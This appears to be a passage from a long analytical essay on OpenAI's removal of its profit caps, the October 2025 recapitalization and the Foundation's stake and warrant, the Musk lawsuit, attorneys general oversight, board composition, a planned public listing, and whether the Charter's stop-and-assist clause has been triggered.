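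Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to drop most of what remained. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI exclusion no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same.

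The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at a total of $38 billion, which should save OpenAI about $97 billion by 2030, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. Unlike the old profit caps, this cap applies to a share of OpenAI's revenue. The money it saves stays in the company and benefits all its shareholders, while profits above the old caps would have gone only to the nonprofit.

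## How the caps were removed and what the nonprofit received

OpenAI took about a year to remove its profit caps. In October 2024 it raised money from investors who could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure. Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the caps, and on 28 October 2025 the company exchanged every capped claim for ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for about a quarter of the shares and a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises far enough.

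### Whether any cap was left by 2023

The profit caps still existed on paper in 2023. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) describes OpenAI Global, the company formed in December 2022 through which Microsoft holds its stake, as a "capped" business. But his lawsuit can be read as claiming that the caps had in effect gone by 2023, so that the nonprofit had little left to lose two years later.

Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Microsoft would earn $92 billion after recovering its $13 billion investment, while other investors and employees would earn about $150 billion. Once Microsoft had recovered its investment, it would take 49 percent of profits and the other investors and employees would take another 49 percent, leaving the nonprofit 2 percent. If the two groups reached their caps, their shares would revert to the nonprofit. Altman told Congress in May 2023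 that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit kept the rest.

The claim is more convincing if "gone" means out of reach. The caps were to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, so the total owed to investors could have grown faster than OpenAI could pay it. But people seldom bargain to remove a limit they never expect to reach, and investors bargained over OpenAI's structure in 2024.

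### Investors who could ask for their money back

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could turn their stakes into debt if OpenAI did not convert to an ordinary for-profit company within two years. OpenAI later described the terms in a court filing, quoted in Not For Private Gain's open letter to the attorneys general (2025). Some investors could drop their funding commitments, and some could redeem their money "with interest", if OpenAI failed "to simplify its capital structure".

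Lenders have a right to be repaid, which shareholders normally lack. At 9 percent interest, for example, $6.6 billion would have become a debt of about $7.8 billion after two years. OpenAI was losing money, so it would probably have had to borrow that sum or raise it from new investors, who could have insisted on the same change.

The next funding round, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced in March 2025, added to the pressure. SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion of it a few days before the restructuring closed. The approval depended on OpenAI completing the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Across the two rounds, about $29 billion depended on OpenAI changing its structure.

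By accepting these terms, OpenAI made it expensive to keep its promise to cap profits. The campaign asked the attorneys general to find out whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved a funding round with such conditions, and what the directors knew at the time.

### The plan of December 2024 and the change of May 2025

OpenAI set out its first restructuring plan in December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would no longer control the company. It would receive shares at a value set by independent advisers, hire its own staff, and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI did not mention the profit caps in the plan.

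A month later the press reported that the nonprofit's stake would be worth about $30 billion. That was 19 percent of OpenAI's October valuation, but only 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which it was then trying to raise money.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI reversed its position on control and announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business and would become a large shareholder. The announcement included a letter in which Altman told employees that the company was replacing its "complex capped-profit structure" with one "where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025).

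Most of the attention went to the nonprofit keeping control. But Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Can’t Have It Both Ways With the Money* that investors "may be cheering the most", because OpenAI also appeared to be removing the 100x cap.

In another letter to the attorneys general that month, the campaign said that abandoning the caps would move potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors, but it focused on keeping the company legally bound to the mission (Not For Private Gain, 2025). This was reasonable, since a capped company that ignored its mission could still have done a great deal of harm. It also meant that fewer people defended the caps than the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI never reversed its decision to remove the caps.

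### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's main reason for removing the caps was to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 it was comparing itself with companies investing hundreds of billions, and it wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In May 2025 Altman wrote that providing AI to everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars. He also said easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things companies would do", according to Fortune (2025).

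OpenAI's lawyers gave California's attorney general a more specific account in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered a petition from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares. They pointed out that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year. They argued that if OpenAI could not keep up, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission.

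The way capped funding works partly supports this argument. Microsoft's cap was about seven times its investment. If OpenAI had raised another $200 billion on those terms, it would have owed the new investors up to $1.4 trillion before the nonprofit received any residual. It could have raised the money at a lower multiple only if investors had been willing to accept one.

Altman gave a different reason in his letter to employees, writing that the caps made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". This is a fair point if the caps were meant only to share a windfall, because competition tends to lower prices and profits, and without trillions in profit there is no windfall to share.

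Altman's reason for removing the caps is weaker if they were also meant to slow a race. A single dominant developer has nobody to race against, so limits on the winner's prize matter most when there are several developers, which is the situation he cited. He could reply that a cap on one company does little when its rivals have none, and that it makes raising money harder for that company. The earlier two-laboratory example supports the first point, since capping one lab reduced corner-cutting by much less than capping both.

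Investors could agree with Altman that the caps would probably never limit their returns and still want them removed, because a small chance of an enormous profit can be worth a lot. Suppose an investor sees a 5 percent chance of making 100 times the investment and otherwise expects only to get the money back. On average, the investment is worth about six times its cost without a cap, but only about one and a half times its cost with a cap of 10 times.

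### The case for keeping the caps

Former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz supported the campaign's open letter of April 2025, which mainly argued that taking control of the company away from the nonprofit would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose. The letter also answered OpenAI's argument about competition, which bears more directly on the caps. It said that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage "by design", and that OpenAI had foreseen the temptation to put investors first when it promised in 2019 to stay committed "regardless of how the world evolves". On this view, OpenAI had made the promise for times when it had trouble raising money, so that trouble did not justify dropping it.

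The letter also quoted Altman. In 2021 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that with very powerful AI systems "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". In 2023 he told Congress that the caps helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission. The campaign asked what had changed by September 2024 to make these protections obstacles.

OpenAI could argue that a capped company that falls behind protects nobody, because it would never earn profits above the caps for the nonprofit to receive. Not For Private Gain replied that if OpenAI's real worry was that a Chinese company would build AGI first, it could give its chips, staff and technology to another American company or to the government. This is close to what the stop-and-assist clause promises. This proposal would not have satisfied anyone who thought OpenAI was more trustworthy than its American rivals, but the campaign listed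 several reasons to doubt that it was, including reports that it had cut back its safety testing.

The campaign also objected to OpenAI's claim that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. It argued that the nonprofit already owned a valuable interest in the business and would only be exchanging it for shares, so any wealth it had afterwards would come mostly from what it had given up.

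In their reply to the other petition, OpenAI's lawyers described the transaction similarly, as an exchange of the nonprofit's existing interests for "a substantial equity stake", and denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. Both sides agreed that this was a trade, and whether the nonprofit did well depends on how much the residual was worth.

### What each side received in October 2025

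OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent before it could trade anything, because Microsoft had held an approval right since 2019. The two companies reached a provisional agreement in September 2025 on their finances, revenue sharing and work on technology, according to The Decoder. OpenAI completed the recapitalization seven weeks later, after the attorneys general had attached conditions and agreed not to object.

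| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

The figures in OpenAI's *Our structure* are from the day the deal closed and imply a valuation of $500 billion. The ownership percentages fall whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others.

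The nonprofit did much better than it would have under the plan reported in January. A 9 to 19 percent stake would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion at the October valuation. Its old interest was harder to value. Reuters had put it at about 2 percent in 2023, but that figure left out the residual.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), stressed that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the old structure, it would have had to wait until OpenAI had earned large profits, decided to pay them out, and paid nearly everyone else.

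Microsoft made the opposite trade, giving up its claim to between 49 and 75 percent of OpenAI's early profits for a smaller, uncapped share of 27 percent. With that share, it would pass its original $92 billion cap once OpenAI had paid out about $341 billion in total, and it would receive $1.35 trillion if OpenAI paid out $5 trillion.

### The nonprofit's payoff before and after

As a simplified comparison, let X be all the profit OpenAI ever pays out and K the total of the capped claims. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received what was left after those claims, X − K, or nothing if X was smaller than K. Under the new one, the Foundation receives 0.26X. The two amounts are equal when X = K / 0.74.

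This leaves out the warrant, the timing of payments, any later fall in the Foundation's percentage, and the nonprofit's own capped claim of about $6 billion.

The best-documented figure for K is the $275 billion that Schizer, Musk's expert witness, gave for the 2023 agreement. Kahn's figures add up to $255 billion. Neither total includes the investors who joined in 2024 and 2025, so the table also uses an assumed $500 billion. The $1.7 trillion column shows what $275 billion would become after ten annual increases of 20 percent if OpenAI paid out nothing in the meantime.

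| Total paid out (X) | Old structure, K = $275 billion | Old structure, K = $500 billion | Old structure, K = $1.7 trillion | New structure, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $25 billion | $0 | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $500 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Both structures pay the same at | $372 billion | $676 billion | $2.3 trillion | |

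The exchange leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a successful ordinary company, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the profits people expect from AGI, which is the outcome the caps were written for.

How bad this trade was depends on how likely that outcome is. Suppose total payouts will be either $300 billion or $5 trillion. With K at $275 billion, the old structure is worth more to the nonprofit on average if the chance of the larger payout is above about 1.5 percent. With K at $1.7 trillion, the threshold is about 4 percent. A company that says its mission is to build AGI presumably puts the chance higher than that. A charity might still prefer a smaller, more certain sum that arrives sooner, since money spent on safety before AGI could do more good than money spent afterwards.

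OpenAI's best reply is that the caps would have made X smaller, because the company would have had less money to grow. With K at $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received $260 billion from total payouts of $535 billion under the old structure, the same amount it would receive from $1 trillion under the new one. So the nonprofit gained if removing the caps raised payouts to $1 trillion from less than $535 billion. For it to gain at $5 trillion, the caps would have had to hold payouts below about $1.6 trillion, a loss of more than two thirds. The smaller loss is plausible for a company that was struggling to raise money, but the larger one is harder to believe, although a laboratory that runs out of chips late in a race might lose nearly everything.

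The exchange also changed what people gain from each additional dollar, which matters more for racing. Under the old structure, an investor who had reached the cap had no financial reason to want OpenAI to earn more. Now no investor or employee has a cap. OpenAI accurately describes the shared ownership as "aligning long-term incentives", but this also means that the Foundation, which can replace the company's directors, earns 26 cents from every dollar of profit, including the early dollars from which it used to earn almost nothing. If the Foundation's directors consider money, they have more reason than before to want the business to grow quickly.

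### What the warrant and the rising caps change

The warrant is meant to give the Foundation back part of what it lost in the most successful outcomes. According to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires in 2040, the more shares the Foundation will get. Starting from the October 2025 valuation, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime.

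OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot say what it is worth. Hypothetically, the warrant might let the Foundation buy shares equal to 10 percent of those that now exist, at ten times the October 2025 price. If the share price ends up at twenty times the October 2025 price, each right would be worth half a share, and the company could settle the warrant by issuing new shares equal to 5 percent of the current total. The Foundation's holding would then rise from 26 percent to about 29.5 percent. Under the old structure with the 2023 caps, the nonprofit would have received about 97 percent of $10 trillion in total payouts. The warrant would have to be many times larger than in this example to make up the difference.

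The campaign Not For Private Gain said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that its view of the Foundation's stake depended largely on these undisclosed terms. It would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, based on the projections OpenAI had shown investors, but it thought this unlikely. It also worried that the warrant would encourage speed, because the Foundation's directors decide on safety and the Foundation would gain if the share price rose tenfold by the deadline.

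This worry is reasonable, but the details weaken it somewhat. The Foundation gets no extra shares for reaching the threshold early, because only the price at the end of the 15 years counts. The Foundation might lose nothing from a two-year delay for safety in 2027 if the company recovered by 2040. The pressure not to delay would be much stronger in the late 2030s if the price were just short of the threshold.

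The old structure also gave the nonprofit a reason to hurry once the caps began to rise. If the 20 percent rule applied to every holder, each year of delay increased the amount they could collect ahead of the nonprofit. The nonprofit's 26 percent holding does not shrink if OpenAI takes longer to make a profit, unless the company sells more shares to cover the delay.

The rising caps also affect whether $130 billion was a fair price for the nonprofit's old rights. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and its capped holders could never receive more than $275 billion, those rights were worth at least $225 billion, which is $95 billion more than the shares the nonprofit received. Without counting the warrant, $130 billion was a fair price only if the capped claims were worth about $370 billion. This is possible, because the 20 percent rule alone would have raised a $275 billion cap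 to $330 billion by the start of 2026 and kept raising it afterwards, and newer investors also had claims. The estimate is crude, since buyers probably agreed to the $500 billion price because they expected the caps to be removed. But if it is roughly right, the nonprofit had already lost a good part of its residual when OpenAI agreed to let the caps rise, two years before it gave up the rest.

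## Who could hold OpenAI to its promises

OpenAI declared in its Charter that its primary duty was to humanity, but humanity cannot sue to enforce that duty. Those who could act on its behalf were the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, the nonprofit's donors, and the attorneys general who supervise charities in California and Delaware. Between 2023 and 2026, each group tried to use its power.

### The board's power on paper

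The nonprofit's directors had the most direct power, because they could dismiss the chief executive, refuse to pay out profits or order the staff to stop training a model. According to OpenAI, the board had eight members when the partnership was announced in 2019, and three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. Only a minority of directors were allowed to hold a financial stake, which meant at most three of the eight.

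OpenAI's 2019 rules did more to protect the board from investors than to help the public hold the board to its promises. An investor who sued over lost profits would have had to overcome a signed agreement that the Charter came first. But if the directors had ignored a rival that met every condition of the stop-and-assist clause, no investor would have sued to make OpenAI give up the race, and the agreement gave outsiders no obvious way to complain. The promise depended on the directors wanting to keep it and knowing when it applied.

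OpenAI's directors were not always well informed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to testimony that GeekWire found in the court documents. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman called the launch a research preview of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. Directors who knew so little about their own company's launch would have struggled to judge whether a rival was within two years of AGI.

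### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the directors used their strongest power by dismissing Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not accuse him of breaking the Charter, so the crisis tested the board's control of the company, not the stop-and-assist clause.

The directors gave Mira Murati, their choice for interim chief executive, less than a day's notice that they were firing Altman. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, resigned within hours, and so did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

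These employees had agreed that the Charter came before their own stakes, even if the stakes became worthless. But the agreement didn't stop them from leaving, and Microsoft's offer would let them keep most of the stakes' value if they did. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would spend about $25 billion to hire the team, enough to match their pay and the unvested shares OpenAI had promised them.

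By Tuesday the remaining directors were negotiating their own replacement, and Altman was texting Microsoft about who should take over. When he asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No". Kevin Scott twice gave a candidate a "strong no". The candidates' names are blacked out in the court's copy. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, but Altman was willing to accept him. OpenAI announced Altman's return with that board the same night.

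GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to "a shadow veto". That seems fair for the candidates Nadella and Scott rejected, but less so for the final three. Summers was chosen despite Smith's worry, and D'Angelo was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. The old board was also negotiating through Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, and the exhibits Musk's lawyers chose do not include those conversations. Still, a company with no seat on the board was helping to choose the people who would decide whether OpenAI ever applied the clause. The 2019 rules limited how directors with a stake could vote, but did not stop the largest investor from screening directors.

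The board may have lost partly because it handled the dismissal badly. It explained itself in one vague sentence and had no replacement ready who wanted to stay. It might have kept more of the staff if it had published its reasons. But employees would have lost much more from a decision to stop competing than from the dismissal of a popular chief executive, and another company could have made them the same kind of offer.

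The crisis also made investors warier of the nonprofit. They told Altman they did not want its board to be able to put their money at risk again, according to Fortune (2025). Within a year of his return, they wrote this into the terms of the October 2024 funding round.

### Musk's lawsuit

Donors can sometimes sue when a charity misuses their gifts, and Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal arrangement in which someone who accepts money for a charitable purpose must use it for that purpose.

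The weakness of Musk's case was that he had little in writing. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a contract. His lawyer said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring, but in January 2026 she let the charitable trust claim go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk claimed to have made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

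Neither condition was the stop-and-assist clause, which OpenAI published two months after Musk left the board, so he could have won on every point without anyone applying it. The profit caps mattered mainly to whether he had sued in time. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and he sued in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

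On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict form required them to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

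The jury's finding was only advisory, because Musk was asking for remedies that a judge decides. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and said she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot". Her acceptance will make an appeal harder, since appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact backed by good evidence.

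The verdict, which OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt described to reporters as "a substantive one", addressed Musk's delay in suing. No judge or jury has ruled on whether OpenAI kept its founding promises. The case also shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a promise that a charity abandons gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, he would have had to argue that OpenAI was no longer a charity just after it had promised the nonprofit all profits above the caps. He waited until more of the structure had changed, and the jury found that this was too late.

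Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). He could not do so immediately, because his antitrust claims are still undecided and appeals normally have to wait for a final judgment on the whole case. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate judgment on the claims she had dismissed. She had not granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers filings in the case up to August 2026. There seems to be no later report of either step. The Ninth Circuit appeal mentioned in some news stories is by Musk's company xAI, in a separate trade secrets case.

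The claims might also end in a private settlement. In July the trial judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex (2026). Unless the trial judge grants Musk's request, the mediation appears to include the charitable trust claim, so he and OpenAI could settle it without anyone else having a say.

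### What the attorneys general obtained

Unlike a donor, who can complain about a gift, an attorney general can act for everyone a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorneys general also have more time, since California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

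The attorneys general of Delaware and California had their best opportunity in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure without a legal fight. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's Rob Bonta persuaded OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, but they did not preserve the profit caps.

The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. Under paragraph 4, the business "will publish" the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The stop-and-assist clause is not in the memorandum. Jennings announced a slightly stronger condition, that the business would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but she did not mention the clause either.

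The Charter's legal position is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019. OpenAI could arguably meet the California condition by leaving the Charter on its website. The memorandum does not expressly require OpenAI to tell the attorney general before changing the text. It does require notice of some changes to the "Delaware charter", but that phrase refers to the company's certificate of incorporation, a separate legal document.

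| Matter | OpenAI LP from 2019 | OpenAI Group from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the Charter | The partnership's primary fiduciary obligation | A published description of the company's principles |
| What comes before investors | The Charter, in every decision | The mission, in decisions about safety and security |
| Directors' financial interests | Only a minority may hold a stake, and only those without one vote on conflicts | Most of the company's directors must be independent, in the judgment of the company's own board |
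| Approval of a merger | Majority of limited partners by money contributed | The Foundation, after 21 days' notice to California's attorney general if control changes |

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum is probably the most useful condition for the clause. It says that when the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The clause is in the Charter's section on long-term safety, so a director could argue that deciding to stop competing with a careful rival is a safety decision. The company's lawyers might answer that leaving a market is a business decision, and neither the memorandum nor the Charter settles the question.

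The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests, and a contract gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions. It could use these powers to slow OpenAI down, but they do not obviously allow it to give a rival staff or computing power. The Foundation would have to persuade or replace the company's directors to do that.

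Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize opposition to the restructuring, counted the committee's powers and the rule on safety decisions as two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

Bonta can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his office's consent. The Foundation must also pay the reasonable cost of any experts he hires to review a major change. But he gets notice of most changes and no veto, so to stop one he would have to persuade a judge within about three weeks. The Foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which its own board may decide to give up.

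Both attorneys general promised to watch OpenAI closely. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a statement Not For Private Gain cited with approval. Bonta sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that a state will act when OpenAI's systems harm someone. It is much less clear that a state would sue OpenAI for failing to help a competitor. The harm would be a greater risk of some future accident, and the state would have to prove what a vague promise required.

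### The Foundation's board after a year

The Foundation's control of the company depends on who its directors are, and most of them also sit on the company's board.

The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was already one. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. These appointments brought the Foundation to eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a one-year assessment by critics of the restructuring.

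If all eleven vote, the Foundation needs six votes to overrule the company. Kolter and Christiano would have to win over four people who had probably helped make the decision. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that the Foundation met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. An approaching deadline would explain the timing just as well, and Christiano can vote whatever the reason for his appointment.

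Shared directors have some advantages. Toner and McCauley, who were outsiders, learned about ChatGPT from social media, while directors who also sit on the company's board should see its plans before the public does. OpenAI also has to train shared directors every year in their duties to each board. But an informed director who is used to thinking about growth may be a weaker check than an uninformed one who isn't used to it, and the agreement requires only two directors with no such conflict. As chair of the safety committee, Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and see its papers without sharing the board's responsibilities. Christiano would probably be more useful with the same access.

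The critics also worry about directors' investments in OpenAI's suppliers and partners. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents from Musk's trial, reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". The stakes are a reason to look closely at the contracts, but they do not show that the prices were unfair or that these directors voted on them.

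The 2019 rules would not have covered this problem. They limited stakes in the partnership, and Altman told Congress in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He could have counted as a director without a stake while owning a large part of a supplier that would earn more if OpenAI grew faster.

Some of the critics' other charges are weaker. They say OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI did shorten the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filing, but in October 2025 Delaware still described the legal mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The critics also say the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but no paragraph does so directly. The company must give the Foundation, without charge, the people, models and services it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what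 is reasonable. So if the committee has too few people, as the critics believe, the Foundation could fix that itself.

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence of it ever "imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, since the directors at least tried to do so. But they failed, and their successors had seen what happened.

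OpenAI disputes the general picture. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. After the verdict in Musk's case, Savitt described OpenAI as "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". In January 2026 the company called the Foundation one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. Wealth helps the Foundation do good, but the Foundation's ability to restrain the company comes from the Class N shares and from directors willing to use them.

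### What a public listing would change

OpenAI has taken the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak. A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a draft before investors see it. In November Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

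By 5 December OpenAI had still not set a date for going public. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which relays American press reports, describes a company under financial strain, with revenue about 20 percent below its internal target for the last quarter of the year and only $11 billion raised of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its own listing a few weeks earlier. Brockman told staff that OpenAI was going to be a public company, that its business figures would face closer scrutiny, and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. He considered two years an eternity in AI. Under the stop-and-assist clause, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders are meant to consider giving up the race because of what a rival might do in the next two years.

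On paper, the Foundation would stay in charge after a listing. According to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the Foundation would still choose the directors through its Class N shares, even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The article describes OpenAI as the first listed company that a charity would control. It also reports that a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose the financial risks of this arrangement.

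A stock market listing would make it harder for the Foundation to use its control. In 2023 employees held stakes that they could not easily sell, and Microsoft took a weekend to estimate their value. With a public share price, shareholders would see within minutes how much a decision to stop competing had cost them. The directors would be free to ignore the share price on a safety question, but they would still need to keep employees whose savings had fallen.

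Going public could also give outsiders a way to enforce the mission. Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated benefit and the interests of other people. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would cost $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, although judges give directors a lot of freedom in how they strike the balance.

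Investors will also expect OpenAI to warn them about anything that could seriously reduce the value of their shares. That would include a promise to stop competing with a rival, if OpenAI still considers itself bound by it. The company's lawyers would have to decide whether to list the clause as a risk, and leaving it out would suggest that they did not expect OpenAI to keep its promise.

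## Whether the clause's condition has been met, and what OpenAI says now

A 2026 essay, summarized for software developers in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, argued that OpenAI had met its own example of a condition that would trigger the clause and should stop competing. Altman had kept shortening his predictions and now expected AGI in roughly two years, while public rankings had OpenAI's flagship models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

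Altman's forecast of when AGI would arrive gives the argument some support, even though he was not estimating a rival's chance of building it. If OpenAI expects to build AGI in two years and another lab is ahead, that lab should get there at least as soon. The conclusion still depends on whether Altman's forecast is right, whether the lab at the top of a ranking is nearer to AGI, and whether it is a lab that OpenAI promised to help.

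### How close anyone is to AGI

If Brockman meant "Welcome to the AGI era" literally in September 2026, the clause has lapsed, because OpenAI promised to stop only for a project that came close to AGI "before we do". But that same month OpenAI was still aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its post *Research acceleration*. A company whose systems already did most valuable work better than people would probably have automated its own researchers too.

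OpenAI has also used more than one definition of AGI. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention economically valuable work. A system could outscore most people on exams and still do little of the work they are paid for, so a rival might meet the 2023 definition years before it met the Charter's.

Forecasters outside OpenAI disagree widely, partly because they have answered different questions. Jack Clark, once OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, which he co-founded, gave his estimate in May 2026, according to The Decoder. The dates from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are from July. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*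 (2026). The last column applies the Charter's two-year window from December 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Better than even by December 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Yes, narrowly |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | No |
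| Superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | No |
| Experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | No |

Where the answer is yes, the event is narrower than AGI as the Charter defines it. An AI that could design its successor might still leave most nursing, building and teaching to people. The Institute's definition is stricter than the Charter's because it requires the AI to beat the best professionals in every occupation covered, but looser because it leaves out physical work.

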